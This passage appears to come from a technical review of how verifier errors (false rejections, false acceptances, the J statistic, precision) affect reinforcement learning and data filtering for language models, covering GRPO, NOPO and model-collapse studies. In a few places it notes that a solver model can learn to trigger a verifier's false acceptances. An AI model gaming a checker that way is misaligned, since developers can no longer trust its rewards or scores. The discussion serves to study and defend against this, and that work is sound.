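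The same thing happens on a smaller scale when false rejections cluster on certain problems. Suppose a group contains four correct responses and the verifier's false rejection rate is 10%. If its errors are independent, it rejects all four only 0.01% of the time. If it always accepts or rejects all four together, it rejects them all 10% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem, although differences in difficulty may explain part of it.

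False acceptances that a model can learn to trigger do the most damage.

### Why a more accurate verifier often adds little

Replacing a rule-based checker with a better one usually brings only small gains in training. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, which matches answers far more accurately than the Math-Verify library, added 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. A combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. TinyV's gains were similarly small on questions that weren't chosen for being hard to check.

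If a checker's errors are random, removing the last few helps little. Cutting the false rejection rate from 10% to 2%, with no false acceptances, raises J from 0.90 to 0.98 and strengthens the basic signal by only 9%. A solver trained with the less accurate checker may also learn to avoid the formats that checker rejects, which reduces the more accurate checker's advantage.

Accuracy on a fixed test set is also measured on different answers from those the verifier judges during training. The solver's responses change as it trains, and a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to catch, so J may fall as the solver improves. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the solver's own responses at the start and end of training.

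Accuracy still matters when the verifier is poor. In one cited study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the solver worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that moderately accurate text-scoring models trained better language models than highly accurate ones did. Those models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, so the result may not apply to accept-or-reject verdicts.

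Developers who know the verifier's error rates can also correct the reward instead of replacing the verifier. The corrected reward, (reward − FAR) / J, averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. This is the formula for correcting a judge's score, applied to a single response. But GRPO's normalisation cancels this rescaling, so developers have to apply the correction after normalising. It then works much like a higher learning rate and also magnifies the noise.

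*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding from a correction of this kind. The method assumes that errors are random. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a related correction failed even with the true error rates when the wrong labels followed the solver's own mistakes.

### Filtering data for retraining

A verifier can also filter training data. The model generates data, the verifier rejects some of it, and the developer retrains the model on the rest. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this process for linear regression, where the model learns the coefficients that relate inputs to an output. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a data point if the output is close enough to what that estimate predicts.

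In the first round, filtering reduces random error, since the model can learn from many accepted points, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. The round therefore helps most when the model started with little real data and the verifier is nearly right. Over many rounds, the pull dominates and the model converges to the verifier's estimate, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center".

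For example, suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the model starts at 8. If each round halves the model's distance from 11, its estimates are 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and so on. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A stricter filter would change only how quickly the model approaches 11.

Yi and colleagues also tested the process on a small image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a verifier, its digits looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly. The experiment shows that filtering can add information the model lacked, though the verifier had to get that information from another source.

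False rejection can produce this kind of bias in language models too. Suppose correct answers come equally in two formats, and a verifier accepts 90% of those in format A but only 45% of those in format B. If each retrained model reproduces the mix of accepted answers, the odds of format B halve every round, and its share falls from 50% to 3% after five rounds. The measured false rejection rate falls from 32.5% to about 11% because the model has nearly stopped writing answers in format B.

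Even a verifier with access to the true value can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studied a verifier that accepts an answer only if it lies within a fixed distance of the true value. A smaller distance makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When retraining updated only some of the model's parameters, the error fell and then rose as the filter became stricter.

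The variety of the generated answers also matters. If the model adds little randomness to its answers, the filter mostly accepts answers the model already gets right, and retraining on them improves the model little. A moderate amount of randomness worked best. The original error shrinks by a constant factor each round if retraining updates every parameter, enough answers pass the filter, and the accepted distance is small compared with the randomness.

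### Learning only from rejections

Some checks, such as running a program on two valid tests, can find errors but can't show that an answer is correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes NOPO, a method that never rewards accepted responses directly.

NOPO trains the model to make rejected responses less likely. This effect weakens once a response has become much less likely than it was under the original model. NOPO also multiplies the effect by the share of responses in the group that the verifier accepted. If the verifier rejects 12 of 16 responses, each rejection gets a weight of 0.25. If it rejects all 16, the weight is zero, because the group contains no example of what the model should do instead.

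The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The reward came from about two public tests per problem, and the final grading used a fuller set.

| Chance that at least one attempt is correct | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

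NOPO did best with many attempts, but GRPO was far better with one. NOPO's advantage is therefore useful mainly to someone who can pick out the correct attempt. The researchers trained and evaluated the models on the same problems, though they didn't use the full tests in training. On three other sets of programming problems, NOPO still averaged 29.5% with 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% for GRPO.

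The method depends on rejections being right. A valid test can't reject a correct program, but Xu and colleagues note that a language model can reject a correct solution. For mathematics, they had each model check its own answers and told it to accept anything it was unsure about. The reported figures imply that the 4-billion-parameter model rejected only about 0.5% of correct answers, but it caught 12.5% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.12. With that model, NOPO beat GRPO by only 0.9 points. With the 8-billion-parameter model, NOPO scored 0.4 points lower than GRPO.

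A stricter verifier would reject more answers, but more of those rejections would be mistakes. With the verifier and the strong solver from the earlier worked example, two-thirds of the answers NOPO trains the model against would be correct.

If the errors were random, NOPO would still favour correct answers on balance, because the verifier rejects 20% of correct responses and 90% of wrong ones. The difference between those rates is again J. But if the false rejections all fell on one valid method, NOPO would keep making that method less likely, with no direct reward for correct responses to offset this. A method that the verifier always rejects would avoid the penalty only in groups where the verifier rejects every response.

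### Precision or J

Gupta and Joshi list the choice between precision and J as an open disagreement, with Plesner and colleagues favouring precision and Rad and colleagues favouring J. However, Plesner and colleagues state in the current version of their paper that their experiments don't establish a general preference.

Their evidence includes two language models that predicted whether programs would pass the unit tests. Both accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the 4-billion-parameter verifier had lower precision than the 30-billion one. The solver's score peaked at 0.704 with the smaller verifier, 0.871 with the larger one and 0.900 with real tests. Lower precision may explain the smaller verifier's worse result, but worse training could also have lowered its precision, because each verifier judged the solver it was training and precision depends partly on how often the solver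 is right.

A separate test varied the two error rates directly, but it couldn't settle the question either. For each group of responses, the researchers decided at random whether to reject all the correct ones and, separately, whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only one of these happened, every response in the group got the same reward, so the group provided no learning signal. Swapping the two error rates therefore didn't change the learning signal.

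When a verifier's errors are random, J predicts the strength of the learning signal better than precision does. Suppose a solver is right 12.8% of the time. One verifier rejects 70% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, so its precision is 100% and its J is 0.3. Another accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones, so its precision is 33% and its J is 0.7. With groups of eight answers, the second verifier gives a learning signal about 75% stronger, assuming all problems are equally hard.

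The first verifier would be the better filter for retraining, since two-thirds of the data the second accepted would be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case, in which a verifier with a precision of only 25–39% improved training when researchers used its verdicts to weight votes among answers, but harmed it when they used the same verdicts as a strict filter.

Precision also deserves more weight in reinforcement learning when the solver might learn to trigger false acceptances. But high precision measured before training offers little protection, because the solver may later learn to produce new kinds of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.
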